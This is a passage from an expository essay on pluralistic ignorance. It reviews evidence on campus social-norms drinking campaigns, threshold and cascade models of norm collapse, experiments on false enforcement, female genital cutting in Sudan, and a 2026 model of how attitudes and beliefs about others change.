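A college must also decide whose norm to publicize. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (Perkins, 2002) reviews how several groups, including parents, influence students' drinking. If students mainly drink as their friends do, and already know how much their friends drink, the campus average will matter little to them. The residence-hall study offers some evidence that the wider group does matter, because students' misperceptions of their peers' drinking predicted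 their own drinking. But this is also a correlation, and heavy drinkers may simply assume that others drink as they do.

### An hour of discussion

Schroeder and Prentice ran an experiment on attitudes rather than behavior. During their first week of classes, 452 new Princeton students attended one-hour sessions with people who lived near them. They all watched a seven-minute video of students drinking at parties and then talked for 20 minutes. In half the sessions, an older student explained that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and the group discussed how the mistake arises. In the other half, the group discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

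Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire that did not mention the sessions. Those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, while the others reported 5.05. Roughly a fifth of each group did not drink at all, so the difference came from students drinking less rather than stopping.

The evidence that one hour of conversation reduced drinking by almost 40% is fragile. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the test treated the 143 students as independent, although they had attended the sessions, about 24 in all, with neighbors who would later go to the same parties. If neighbors tended even modestly to drink alike, the result would not be significant. Schroeder and Prentice also had to stop collecting answers when the student newspaper published an article about the project. There was no untreated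 group, because the university did not want to leave any students without a program. The difference might therefore have arisen because the discussion of responsible decisions made students drink more, although Schroeder and Prentice think that unlikely.

They also found that the program had not reduced drinking by correcting students' beliefs about how others felt. Students who had heard about pluralistic ignorance gave estimates of the average student's comfort that were no lower than the other group's. Across both groups, the gap between students' own comfort and their estimate of the average shrank from 0.78 points to 0.25, by about the same amount in each.

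Schroeder and Prentice proposed instead that discussing pluralistic ignorance had weakened the norm's hold on students who worried about disapproval. They had used a questionnaire to measure every student's fear of being judged. Among students who had discussed responsible decisions, those who feared judgment drank more than average however comfortable with drinking they thought others were. The less fearful students drank less when they saw themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Among students who had learned about pluralistic ignorance, both groups drank less when they saw themselves this way, and so seemed free to act on their own discomfort.

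The discussion may have taught students how much their classmates differed, which could explain this result even though both groups had the same estimate of the average. Suppose a student rates his comfort at 4, on a campus where the true average is 5.3 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely views are spread, is 2.7. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 32 of every 100 classmates are less comfortable than he is. If he overestimates the average as 7, he will think only 13 are. If he also thinks his classmates are more alike than they are, with a standard deviation of 1.5, he will think only 2 are. Correcting only his belief about the spread would raise that number from 2 to 13.

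Schroeder and Prentice think that underestimating how much classmates vary may do more harm than misjudging the average. At the end of the study, they did not measure how varied students thought their classmates were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a poster that gives only a campus average leaves out the more useful information.

Wardwell reported that a six-day hiking trip for new students also corrected some of their mistakes about alcohol norms. Groups of about ten students walked with two older leaders and talked at length about what they expected and feared. Students who sign up for such a trip may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it suggests that conversation can correct the error without anyone presenting a survey result.

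### Tests of the campaigns

Posters are much cheaper than discussion groups, and by the early 2000s many colleges had adopted them. In 2003 Henry Wechsler and colleagues at Harvard compared 37 colleges that had social norms marketing programs with 61 that did not, using national surveys from 1997 to 2001. At the colleges with programs, none of seven measures of drinking decreased, and two increased, the share of students who had drunk in the past month and the total amount students drank. The results were no better when the researchers accounted for how long a program had run or how many students had seen it.

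The comparison was large, but the colleges chose whether to run a campaign. A college where drinking is getting worse has more reason to start one, which could hide a program's benefits. Wechsler's team also relied on administrators to say whether their college had a program, and some of those programs may have been minimal.

William DeJong of Boston University and his colleagues assigned colleges to campaigns at random, so that the colleges did not choose whether to run one. Their first trial, published in 2006, included 18 colleges and ran campaigns for three years. By the end, students at the colleges with campaigns gave lower estimates of other students' drinking than students at the comparison colleges did. They also drank less by several measures, including drinks per week and the most they had drunk on a recent occasion.

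When DeJong's team took students' estimates into account, the difference in drinking shrank by 16% to 40%, depending on the measure. One would expect this if the campaigns worked partly by correcting a misperception. Most of the effect remained unexplained, either because the survey measured beliefs imperfectly or because the campaigns also worked in other ways, such as showing that the college was paying attention to drinking.

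The second trial took place at 14 other colleges. In 2009 DeJong and colleagues reported that three years of campaigns there had reduced neither students' drinking nor their estimates of other people's drinking, and they called the result a replication failure. Because the campaigns didn't correct those estimates, the trial doesn't show whether students would have drunk less if they had learned the truth.

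A later trial in Wales shows how hard such campaigns are to test. In *An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence*, Moore, Williams and colleagues (2013) assigned 50 residence halls at four universities either to receive a campaign or not. Because students in different halls mix, 43% of students in the halls without the campaign had seen the posters, compared with 80% in the halls with it. If seeing a poster reduced a student's drinking by one drink a week, the two sets of halls would differ by only 0.37 drinks. A trial would need about seven times as many students to detect that difference as to detect a difference of one drink. Of the 3,800 students surveyed, 554 responded, and little more than half found the messages credible and relevant.

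The broadest summary is a 2015 review by David Foxcroft and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. They examined 70 randomized trials with about 45,000 students, focusing mainly on drinking four months or more after students received information about norms. The students had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, compared with a typical 13.7, and about 3 fewer in every 100 were binge drinkers. They concluded that these effects were too small to matter for policy or practice.

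That conclusion is partly a judgment about value, and a college that can email the information for almost nothing might reasonably disagree. But 0.9 drinks out of 13.7 is a reduction of about 7%, far below the 40% in Schroeder and Prentice's experiment. The review also provides less evidence about posters than its size suggests, because most of its trials tested personal feedback, in which a student reports his own drinking and then sees, on a website or in a letter or meeting, how it compares with other people's. This corrects him more directly than a poster would, because it reaches each student and tells him where he stands. If personal feedback has a small effect, there is little reason to expect more from posters.

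### Were the campaigns too weak?

Defenders of social norms marketing reply that many colleges never tested it fairly, because a few posters that students don't notice or believe can't correct their view of the campus. *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* supports part of this reply. After three years, about two thirds of the students knew of the campaign, but most did not believe its statistics, and heavier drinkers were the most skeptical. Colleges most want to reach these heavier drinkers, who have good reason to doubt a poster about moderation because many of their friends drink as they do.

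A survey of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges also supports the defenders. Estep (2005) reported on this work by Perkins and Haines in *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, an article in Princeton's student newspaper. In *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems* (2005), Perkins, Haines and Rice found less high-risk drinking at colleges where students who had received information about alcohol also had more accurate perceptions of the drinking norm.

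This pattern fits the theory, but the comparison is biased toward it because it selects the colleges where information and accurate beliefs already went together. It doesn't explain why they went together at those colleges and not at others. Those colleges may have run better campaigns, or their students may have drunk less to begin with and so found a message about moderation easier to believe.

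The defenders' other argument is that bars and alcohol advertising can counteract a campaign. A student who passes crowded bars every night sees evidence that seems to contradict the posters. DeJong's team considered this explanation after their second trial, because the colleges in it had more places to buy alcohol nearby than those in the first. In 2011 Richard Scribner and colleagues combined the 32 colleges from both trials and found that campaigns were associated with less drinking where there were few such places, but not where there were many.

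This is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. They assigned the campaigns at random but had no control over how many bars surrounded each college. Colleges with many bars nearby may also be larger, be more urban or have more fraternities, and any of these could make a campaign less effective. Many ways of dividing 32 colleges would separate the successes from the failures. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to choose some colleges with few bars nearby and some with many, predict where the campaigns would work, and then run them again.

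The complaint about weak campaigns is more convincing when it comes to beliefs. In DeJong's first trial, students at colleges with campaigns gave lower estimates of how much other students drank, and drank less themselves, than students at the comparison colleges. In the second, the campaigns had no effect on either. On this evidence, a college should not expect students to drink less unless it can change what they believe about one another. But the campaigns in the second trial ran for three years under researchers who had already succeeded once. Most colleges could not manage as much, so if these campaigns were too weak, the method is too demanding for ordinary use.

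Some later researchers no longer expect information alone to reduce drinking. Murphy, Moore and colleagues (2012), who designed the Welsh trial, argued that corrections need support from measures that address the wider causes of drinking, and ran their campaign alongside a university-wide program to reduce alcohol harm. That seems sensible where students overestimate their classmates' enthusiasm for drinking but also have easy access to alcohol. The large trials mostly told students how much others drank, whereas Schroeder and Prentice told them how others felt about drinking. No trial on the scale of DeJong's has used that approach, so the Princeton findings remain largely untested as a basis for campaigns.

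## How mistaken expectations keep a disliked norm in place

The drinking studies showed that students misjudged one another, but did not establish how much the mistake affected their behavior. A small model shows how such a mistake could keep a group obeying a norm that most of its members dislike.

Imagine a group of 100 people in which 20 endorse a norm and 80 would rather be rid of it. An opponent gains v by breaking the norm. He also expects a penalty, such as mockery or exclusion, and the more people he thinks endorse the norm, the larger the penalty he expects. Let q be the share of the group that he thinks endorses it, and k the penalty he would expect if everyone did. He breaks the norm only when

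v > k × q, which is the same as q < v/k

Suppose that v is 1 and k is 2 for every opponent. Each opponent then breaks the norm if he thinks less than half the group endorses it. The true share is 0.2, so an opponent who knew it would expect a penalty of 0.4 and a net gain of 0.6 from breaking the norm. An opponent who thinks the share is 0.7 expects a penalty of 1.4, so he complies. If all 80 opponents make this mistake, they all comply, as do the 20 supporters.

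Each opponent now sees 99 other people following the norm. If he takes their behavior as a sign of approval, he has no reason to lower his estimate. But their behavior is only weak evidence of approval, because frightened opponents behave exactly as supporters do. He could correct his estimate if he saw somebody break the norm and receive only a light punishment, but nobody breaks it.

The estimate of 0.7 may once have been accurate. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* points out that a shift in private attitudes does not change a norm until the group recognizes the shift. In the model, support could fall from 70 people to 20 without any visible change in behavior.

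The model also shows why a large perception gap and a small one can have the same effect. If the opponents' estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.51, nobody's behavior changes, but if it falls to 0.49, all 80 can act on their own preference. The threshold need not be one half. If v is 1 and k is 5, a Saudi man who shares the average guess that 37% of his peers disapprove of women working expects a penalty of 1.85 and complies with the norm. If he knew that the true figure was 13%, he would expect a penalty of 0.65 and would not comply.

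### How one departure spreads or dies out

People differ in how much they want to break a norm, and this affects what happens after someone does. In a cascade, each person who abandons the norm makes the next more likely to abandon it too.

In a hypothetical student house, all eleven residents drink heavily on Fridays. Three of them like the custom, and the other eight, A to H, would rather stop. Each resident assumes that any housemate who still drinks endorses the custom, and k is again 2. At first A sees all ten housemates drinking, so he expects a penalty of 2.0. He dislikes the custom enough to gain 2.1 by stopping, which is more than the penalty, so he stops.

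| Residents who have stopped | Housemates still drinking, as seen by the next person | Penalty the next person expects | What he would gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 | A: 2.1 | A stops |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1.8 | B: 1.9 | B stops |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 1.6 | C: 1.7 | C stops |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 1.4 | D: 1.5 | D stops |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 1.2 | E: 1.3 | E stops |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | F: 1.1 | F stops |
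| 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.8 | G: 0.9 | G stops |
| 7 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | H: 0.7 | H stops |

By the time H decides, only the three real supporters are still drinking, so his estimate is correct. A stopped drinking even though his estimate was the least accurate in the house.

Now suppose that B's gain from stopping were 1.7 instead of 1.9. A stops as before, but B expects a penalty of 1.8 and keeps drinking. C, who would also gain 1.7, does the same, and the cascade ends with only A having stopped. The average gain among the eight opponents falls only slightly, from 1.40 to 1.375. All eight would still stop if they knew that only three housemates liked the custom.

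The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the general version of this argument in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that person must see do something before doing it too. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one broken window. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, though the two crowds differ by only one person. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

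His formula for the process is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) equals r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people and varied their spread. The formula gives a riot of about four people when the standard deviation is 12, and of nearly all 100 when it is 13. The jump comes at about 12.2, and he could find no obvious sociological explanation for why so small a difference in a crowd has such a large effect.

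It also matters who acts first. Granovetter gave the example of a man in a crowd of 100 who will riot once half the crowd does. Only 48 people are rioting, but they include 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd. If he gives each friend the weight of two strangers, the rioters count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's colleague simulated crowds whose members gave extra weight to friends, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often ended up with one rioter instead of 100.

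### Why collapses surprise people

Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise even their participants. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes his account of the Soviet Union, where communism seemed to have wide support partly because people feared that their neighbors would denounce them. The neighbors were feigning enthusiasm out of the same fear. In such a country, a few people who say what they think can make it easier for others to do so, and apparent support can vanish quickly. Observers can't predict this from public behavior, because preference falsification hides the thresholds that decide the outcome.

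Kuran also explained why revolutions look inevitable afterward. Once a government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say they always hated it. Some of these people are falsifying their preferences again, and their stories make the old opposition seem larger and more obvious than it was.

The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe are the usual example, and they fit Kuran's account well, but they also fit a simpler one. In the model at the start of this section, the expected penalty is k multiplied by q, so a fall in either lowers it. An East German who joined the demonstrations may have discovered that his neighbors disliked the government as much as he did. Or he may have known that for years and decided that protest had become safer because Soviet troops would no longer defend the government. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the size of the crowds.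 They would need to know what people thought their neighbors believed before the protests began.

Chance makes prediction harder still. Granovetter imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, in which crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of the crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14%, one person riots but nobody else will join a lone rioter. About half the crowds end with one rioter or none, although they come from the same city as the crowds that have large riots.

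Famous collapses are poor evidence of how often hidden opposition brings a norm down, because historians write about the crowds that rioted and the governments that fell. A village where most people secretly disliked a custom but kept it for another fifty years leaves no event to study. To estimate the true rate of collapse, researchers would have to find groups with similar hidden opposition before knowing what happened to them, and follow them all.

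Cascades may be somewhat easier to predict than Granovetter's examples imply. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the result less sensitive to exactly who is in the group. In the student house, the cascade stopped after A when B's gain was 1.7. But if B happens to be ill one Friday and doesn't drink, C sees two housemates abstaining, expects a penalty of 1.6 and stops for good. Chance departures from the norm, like B's, can help start a cascade that the exact thresholds would have prevented.

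### Why people enforce norms they reject

The penalty described so far is partly imaginary, because opponents expect punishment from people who privately agree with them. Disliked norms would be fragile if they depended only on this mistake, like the pretense in Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes, which collapses when one child laughs at the naked emperor. Opponents are in a much worse position if other opponents enforce the norm, meaning that they actually criticize, punish or exclude people who break it.

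If 60 of the 80 opponents in the earlier group of 100, where v is 1 and k is 2, would join the 20 supporters in punishing anyone who broke the norm, a person who broke it would face 80 enforcers and a penalty of 1.6. An opponent who knew exactly how few people endorse the norm would still be right to comply.

Centola, Willer and Macy argue that people enforce a norm they wish would disappear because they want to seem sincere. People who believe in the norm often despise those who comply only to fit in, and those who comply for that reason tend to overestimate how easily others can tell. Criticizing a rule-breaker is an easy way for a reluctant follower to look like a believer. A first-year student who drinks to be accepted may therefore mock a student who doesn't drink, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

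Centola and colleagues tested whether this could sustain a norm with almost no real support. They simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. The few believers always follow the norm, and they enforce it when too many neighbors break it. The rest dislike it with varying conviction. An opponent complies if the share of his neighbors who enforce the norm, minus the share who enforce the opposite, exceeds his conviction. He also enforces the norm if that difference exceeds his conviction by more than 12.5 percentage points, a margin that represents the assumed burden of enforcement. At the start, everyone acts as he privately prefers and nobody enforces anything.

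When everyone could see everyone else, five believers did not get any opponents to enforce the norm, because they made up only half of 1% of the people each opponent saw. Scattering the same five at random across the grid did not work either. But when the believers were next to one another, even a handful could set off a cascade that ended with the whole population enforcing the norm.

When three believers live next to one another, an opponent who lives beside all three sees three of his eight neighbors, or 37.5%, enforcing the norm. After subtracting the effort of enforcing, that is enough pressure to make any opponent whose conviction is below 25% enforce it too. Convictions among opponents are spread evenly from 0 to 38%, so about two thirds of opponents in this position start enforcing. Their own neighbors then face three or more enforcers, and the pressure spreads outward. Once everyone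 nearby complies, the believers have nothing left to punish, so they stop enforcing, but the opponents continue to police one another.

Adding more believers sometimes made the norm weaker. Where everyone could see everyone, a cascade started only when believers made up about a third of the population. Beyond that share, they became less effective because they saw so much compliance among themselves that they no longer enforced the norm. The norm also spread less when Centola and colleagues replaced some links between neighbors with links to distant people. Cascades began to weaken when they rewired more than 1% of the links and never occurred above 10%. Two adjacent neighborhoods that had shared three members might now share only one, and a single enforcer could not recruit anyone new. The distant links also gave people a more representative picture of the population.

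That last result depends on what people learn from their contacts. In the simulation, neighbors see only one another's public behavior. But in the vegetarian cooperatives described earlier, members told close friends that they broke the rules, and Centola and colleagues acknowledge that these local ties made people's estimates more accurate. Close ties can therefore hide dissent or reveal it, depending on whether people trust each other enough to talk.

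Surprisingly, the norm collapsed when the simulated opponents gradually came to believe in it. After a long period of universal enforcement, two thirds of the population stopped complying. The first converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressuring others, which allowed opponents with firmer convictions to stop complying. This result depends on the assumption that converts remain lukewarm and rarely enforce the norm. Zealous converts would have kept the norm in place. Most earlier models treat private attitudes as fixed, whereas *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) lets attitudes and beliefs about others change together.

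The simulations show that a few believers could be enough to keep a disliked norm in place if reluctant followers respond to pressure by enforcing it. Centola and colleagues wrote that response into the rules, so the simulations can't show that people actually behave this way.

### Experiments with wine and nonsense

Two of the three researchers then looked for the behavior in real people. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) gave 52 students three cups each of nonalcoholic wine. All three cups came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, whom a computer simulated. All four praised A, and on average they rated B even lower than C. The student then rated the wines publicly, and afterward a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four by giving B the same high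 mark as A.

Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 rated B below the identical A. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to grade the other tasters' ability either publicly or anonymously. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter lower than the conformists in public, but higher when the grades were anonymous. The other students preferred the dissenter either way.

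Some of the 27 may have really preferred A, since cups from the same bottle can taste different to someone who expects a difference (eleven students rated B above A, against the majority's view). But that cannot easily explain why the grades changed with the audience. Students rated the wine before they learned whether their grades would be public, so the conformists in the two conditions should have been alike. Someone who really preferred A would also have had no reason to favor the dissenter in private. The experiment's weakness is its small sample, since the crucial comparison divides 27 people into two groups.

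In a second experiment, researchers gave 76 students a text that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense and attributed it to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a four-point scale, between a C and a D. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73, close to a B. Again, students who had praised the text in public graded their fellow admirers higher than a lone critic when those grades were public, but about equally when they were private. This result is milder than that of the wine experiment because these students hid a neutral opinion of the critic rather than a favorable one.

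There seems to be a limit to what a group can make people say. In an early version of the wine experiment, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine, but the 18 students still rated it well below the untainted one. Willer and colleagues concluded that without severe pressure, people may enforce a false judgment only when they have some doubt about their own. The results are therefore more relevant to matters of taste and propriety than to a custom whose victims know it hurts them.

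The experiments also leave the motive uncertain. A student who publicly marks down the dissenter may be trying to look sincere, as the theory suggests. He may instead just want the approval of the four people who outnumber the dissenter, or want to avoid contradicting his own rating in front of them.

A third experiment tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Another 45 students read about a man who had publicly praised Sokal's text. Some learned that he had rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3, and others that he had given both a 5. The first group guessed that he privately rated the text at 7.73 out of 10, and the second guessed 6.31. The first group was also less inclined to suspect him of pretending. However, both ratings differed between the two versions, and a man who gives a fellow admirer only 5 seems lukewarm about the text. Part of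 the difference in guesses may therefore come from his higher rating of the admirer rather than his lower rating of the critic.

If enforcement does convince people, it both depends on pluralistic ignorance and produces it, because observers mistake reluctant enforcers for believers. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue that, if this holds for groups in general, a norm will have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members. Willer and colleagues' participants were strangers at computer terminals who could criticize each other without consequences. People who depend on a group for friendship or work have more reason to prove themselves by criticizing others, but they risk making a lasting enemy each time they do.

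### Knowing the truth and complying anyway

An opponent of a norm may also follow it simply because he expects everyone else to. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) includes this expectation in its definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should, and may punish them if they don't. Someone who refuses meat only among vegetarians who he thinks expect him to is following a norm, while someone who would refuse it in any company is acting on a conviction.

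The model at the start of this section included only beliefs about what others endorse. Bicchieri's condition suggests that correcting those beliefs may not be enough. A Syracuse fraternity member who is told in private that most of his brothers would accept a Black applicant might still vote no, because he has watched them vote no for years and has no reason to think they have been told too. If the whole house is told together, each man can expect the others to vote differently.

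A disliked norm can persist even when nobody is mistaken about anyone's attitudes. Suppose every family in a village dislikes paying for lavish weddings and knows that the others do too. A family that holds a modest wedding alone may still look poor or stingy beside its neighbors. This is a coordination problem, in which each family does best by doing what the others do, even though all would be better off if they changed together. Telling people what others think can help with pluralistic ignorance, but these families already know. They need a way to change at the same time, such as a public pledge.

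Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy compared the two explanations in a laboratory experiment, *"Everybody's doing it"* (2020). If bad norms are only coordination problems, they should survive even when people know one another's preferences, but if they depend on pluralistic ignorance, uncertainty about those preferences should be crucial. The results clearly supported pluralistic ignorance. As the model predicts, bad norms also needed strong social incentives to persist, since an opponent with little to lose will break the norm whatever he believes the others prefer.

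Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, studied groups in which an unpopular opinion gradually became the majority opinion. Participants chose between acting on their own preferences and conforming to the majority. The results supported the model's prediction that a norm can persist after most people stop favoring it, because people who had come to hold the more popular view did not automatically start acting on it.

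In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler gradually changed participants' preferences so that an established norm became harmful, then tested when groups would abandon it. Anyone who departed from the norm incurred a penalty for not matching the others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96% of cases. Even when groups could set the penalty themselves, many kept the harmful norm because they set the penalty too high. Giving participants a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups abandon the norm. The people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

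The experimenters had decided what each choice was worth to each participant, so they knew roughly where the thresholds were. Nobody has that information about a country or a village, so the 96% success rate doesn't contradict the claim that collapses are hard to predict. The result suggests that people respond to incentives much as the model assumes, and that outsiders fail to predict real collapses because they don't know people's preferences.

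The researchers in these experiments created the norm and paid people to conform, so the results show that social pressure can sustain a harmful norm, but not how often it does. Researchers have to study real customs to find that out.

### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Female genital cutting is one of the most influential examples. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that families cut their daughters because other families do. If men in a community expect to marry women who have been cut, a daughter who has not been cut may be left without a husband, whatever her parents think of the practice. Mackie compared it with footbinding in China, which ended within about a generation once groups of families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Willer and colleagues cite his work in listing infibulation, the most severe form of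 cutting, among practices that people may support in public but question in private.

Mackie's account makes the testable prediction that in most communities, either nearly all families cut or almost none do. If the main reason to cut is that everyone else does, families should feel pressed to join when most others cut and should soon stop when few others do. Neighboring communities could differ sharply.

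Charles Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might hide the truth about a controversial practice, so the researchers relied on a local custom of coloring a girl's feet with henna when she is cut. They recorded which girls had henna as they were about to start school. Their 2015 article in *Science*, *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, reported that rates of cutting varied smoothly from one community to another, with no gap between high and low. Families that cut their daughters and families that did not often lived in the same place.

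This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Mackie's account, in which all families face similar incentives, but weaker evidence against social pressure in general, because pressure can produce a mixed community if families differ enough. Suppose 40 of 100 families would give up cutting whatever their neighbors did, and each of the other 60 would give it up only after 50 families had. The 40 stop, the number never reaches 50, and the other 60 continue indefinitely, only because too few of their neighbors have stopped. If the number of families willing to stop first varied from village to village, rates of cutting would vary smoothly too. A village may also be the wrong group to study, since parents who expect their daughter to marry a relative elsewhere will care more about that relative's family than about the neighbors.

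The difference matters for campaigns that ask part of a community to pledge publicly to stop, in the hope that the rest will follow. In the invented village, if ten more families pledged to stop, all the others would stop too. But if the 60 families cut their daughters because they believe it is right, neither any number of pledges from their neighbors nor accurate news about what the neighbors think would change their behavior. The henna on a girl's feet shows that her parents had her cut. To learn whether pluralistic ignorance played any part, researchers would have to ask parents what they wanted for their daughter and what they thought other parents wanted for theirs.

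## Why beliefs about others lag behind changing attitudes

In the threshold models, people change only their behavior, but over longer periods they also change their minds, and a group can be slow to notice that its members' views have shifted. In national surveys, the share of white Americans who said they would not be upset if a Black neighbor with a similar income and education moved onto their block rose from 35% in 1942 to 84% in 1972. Yet many white Americans went on believing that most others wanted segregation. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes similar delays over caste in India, Roma pupils in Hungarian schools, and men's growing comfort with paternity leave.

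In February 2026, Gavrilets and colleagues published a mathematical model of how such delays arise. In the model, people's actions, private attitudes and beliefs about what others think can all change.

### Speaking, staying silent or backing the other side

Imagine a firm where men have traditionally disapproved of paternity leave and a new norm favors it. Each man can publicly support the new norm (x = 1), publicly support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0). He picks the option with the highest utility, a number for how well it suits him:

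u = bx − c|x| + k1·y·x + k2·ỹ·x

Here y is his private attitude, from −1 (entirely for the old norm) to 1 (entirely for the new one). His second-order belief, ỹ, is his estimate of the average attitude at the firm, on the same scale. The benefit b is what he gains by supporting the new norm and loses by supporting the old one, and c is the effort or risk of taking either side in public. The weight k1 measures how much he minds acting against his own attitude, and k2 measures how much he cares what others think. Silence always has a utility of zero.

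Suppose b and c are both 0.2, k1 is 0.5 and k2 is 1. One man moderately favors leave (y = 0.4) but thinks his colleagues strongly oppose it (ỹ = −0.8).

| Situation | Utility of supporting leave | Utility of silence | Utility of opposing leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The cost c rises to 0.5 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| He learns that ỹ should be 0.4 (c is still 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |

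At the start he publicly opposes leave, which is preference falsification. If taking sides becomes more burdensome, he falls silent. If he learns that his colleagues are as favorable as he is, he supports leave openly. He would also do so after a smaller correction, once his estimate of their views rose above −0.2, even if he still thought they leaned against leave.

The cost c applies to both sides, so lowering it would not help this man. If it fell to zero, he would gain 0.4 from opposing leave instead of 0.2. This complicates Gavrilets and colleagues' advice to make speaking easier in strict societies. In their model, lowering c encourages dissent only among people who already gain more from supporting the new norm than the old one.

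### How honest people come to misjudge one another

After each round of choices, everyone revises his private attitude and then his second-order belief:

new y = y + α1(x − y) + β1·|x̄|·(x̄ − y) + γ1·b

new ỹ = ỹ + α2(y − ỹ) + β2(x̄ − ỹ) + γ2·b

The symbol x̄ stands for the average public position, (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the share of people who publicly support the new norm and q the share who publicly support the old one. This average leaves out people who say nothing. If 10 men speak for leave, 30 speak against it and 60 say nothing, x̄ is −0.5, the same as if everyone spoke and three quarters were opposed.

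Under the first rule, a person's attitude moves toward what they have just done, because people tend to bring their opinions into line with their actions. It also moves toward what others do, more strongly when those others agree with one another, and toward whichever norm benefits the person more. Under the second rule, a person's belief about others moves toward the person's own attitude, the behavior they see and the norm that benefits them more. The parameters α, β and γ set how fast each of these changes happens.

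Silence and preference falsification can mislead people in this model, but a gap between attitudes and beliefs about them can open without either, partly because a public choice between two sides doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. A man whose attitude weakens from −0.8 to −0.3 still honestly opposes leave, so his colleagues can't see that he is wavering. The first men to change sides are too few to shift the average much.

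The gap can also grow after everyone has changed sides. Suppose all the men at the firm mildly favor leave, know that the others do too, and support it openly. Set each α and β to 0.1 and leave out the benefit terms for simplicity.

| Round | Private attitude | Second-order belief | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.280 | −0.080 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.360 | −0.128 |
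| 5 | 0.738 | 0.574 | −0.164 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.807 | −0.107 |
| 20 | 0.991 | 0.968 | −0.023 |

Each man's own public support and that of his colleagues make him more convinced. In the first round, his estimate of their attitudes rises only because of what he sees them do. He also projects his own new enthusiasm onto them, but slowly, so for a while every man thinks he is keener than the rest.

The lag depends on how fast people learn. If the men learned three times as fast from one another's behavior (β2 = 0.3), their estimate would jump to 0.44 in the first round, above the true 0.36. So beliefs lag in these equations only if people revise their estimate of the group's opinion more slowly than they revise their own opinion, which is plausible but needs evidence.

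### Tight and loose cultures

Gelfand's earlier research compares tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, with loose ones, which tolerate more deviance. Japan, Singapore and Germany are examples of tight cultures, and Brazil and Spain of loose ones. Gavrilets and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 people at different levels of tightness. They assumed that people in tight cultures care more about others' opinions (a larger k2), are less bothered by acting against their own (a smaller k1), and revise their attitudes and beliefs more slowly. They also assumed that in loose cultures, the benefit of a new norm changes people's own attitudes faster than it changes their beliefs about others.

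The gap between attitudes and beliefs peaked early and high in the loose populations, then fell. It was smaller but lasted longer in the tight ones. Preference falsification declined steadily in both, so a survey taken partway through could show very little of it while people still badly misjudged one another.

Where people were not strongly attached to the old norm, the loose populations were ahead in adopting a beneficial new one after 500 rounds. After 25,000 rounds the tight populations had overtaken them. People in loose cultures who firmly believed in the old norm kept to it despite the incentives, whereas people in tight cultures were more willing to follow the majority once it had switched.

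People's beliefs about others' attitudes also varied less than the attitudes themselves, so people underestimated how divided their society was. The Princeton students in Prentice and Miller's study had likewise underestimated the variety of views on campus.

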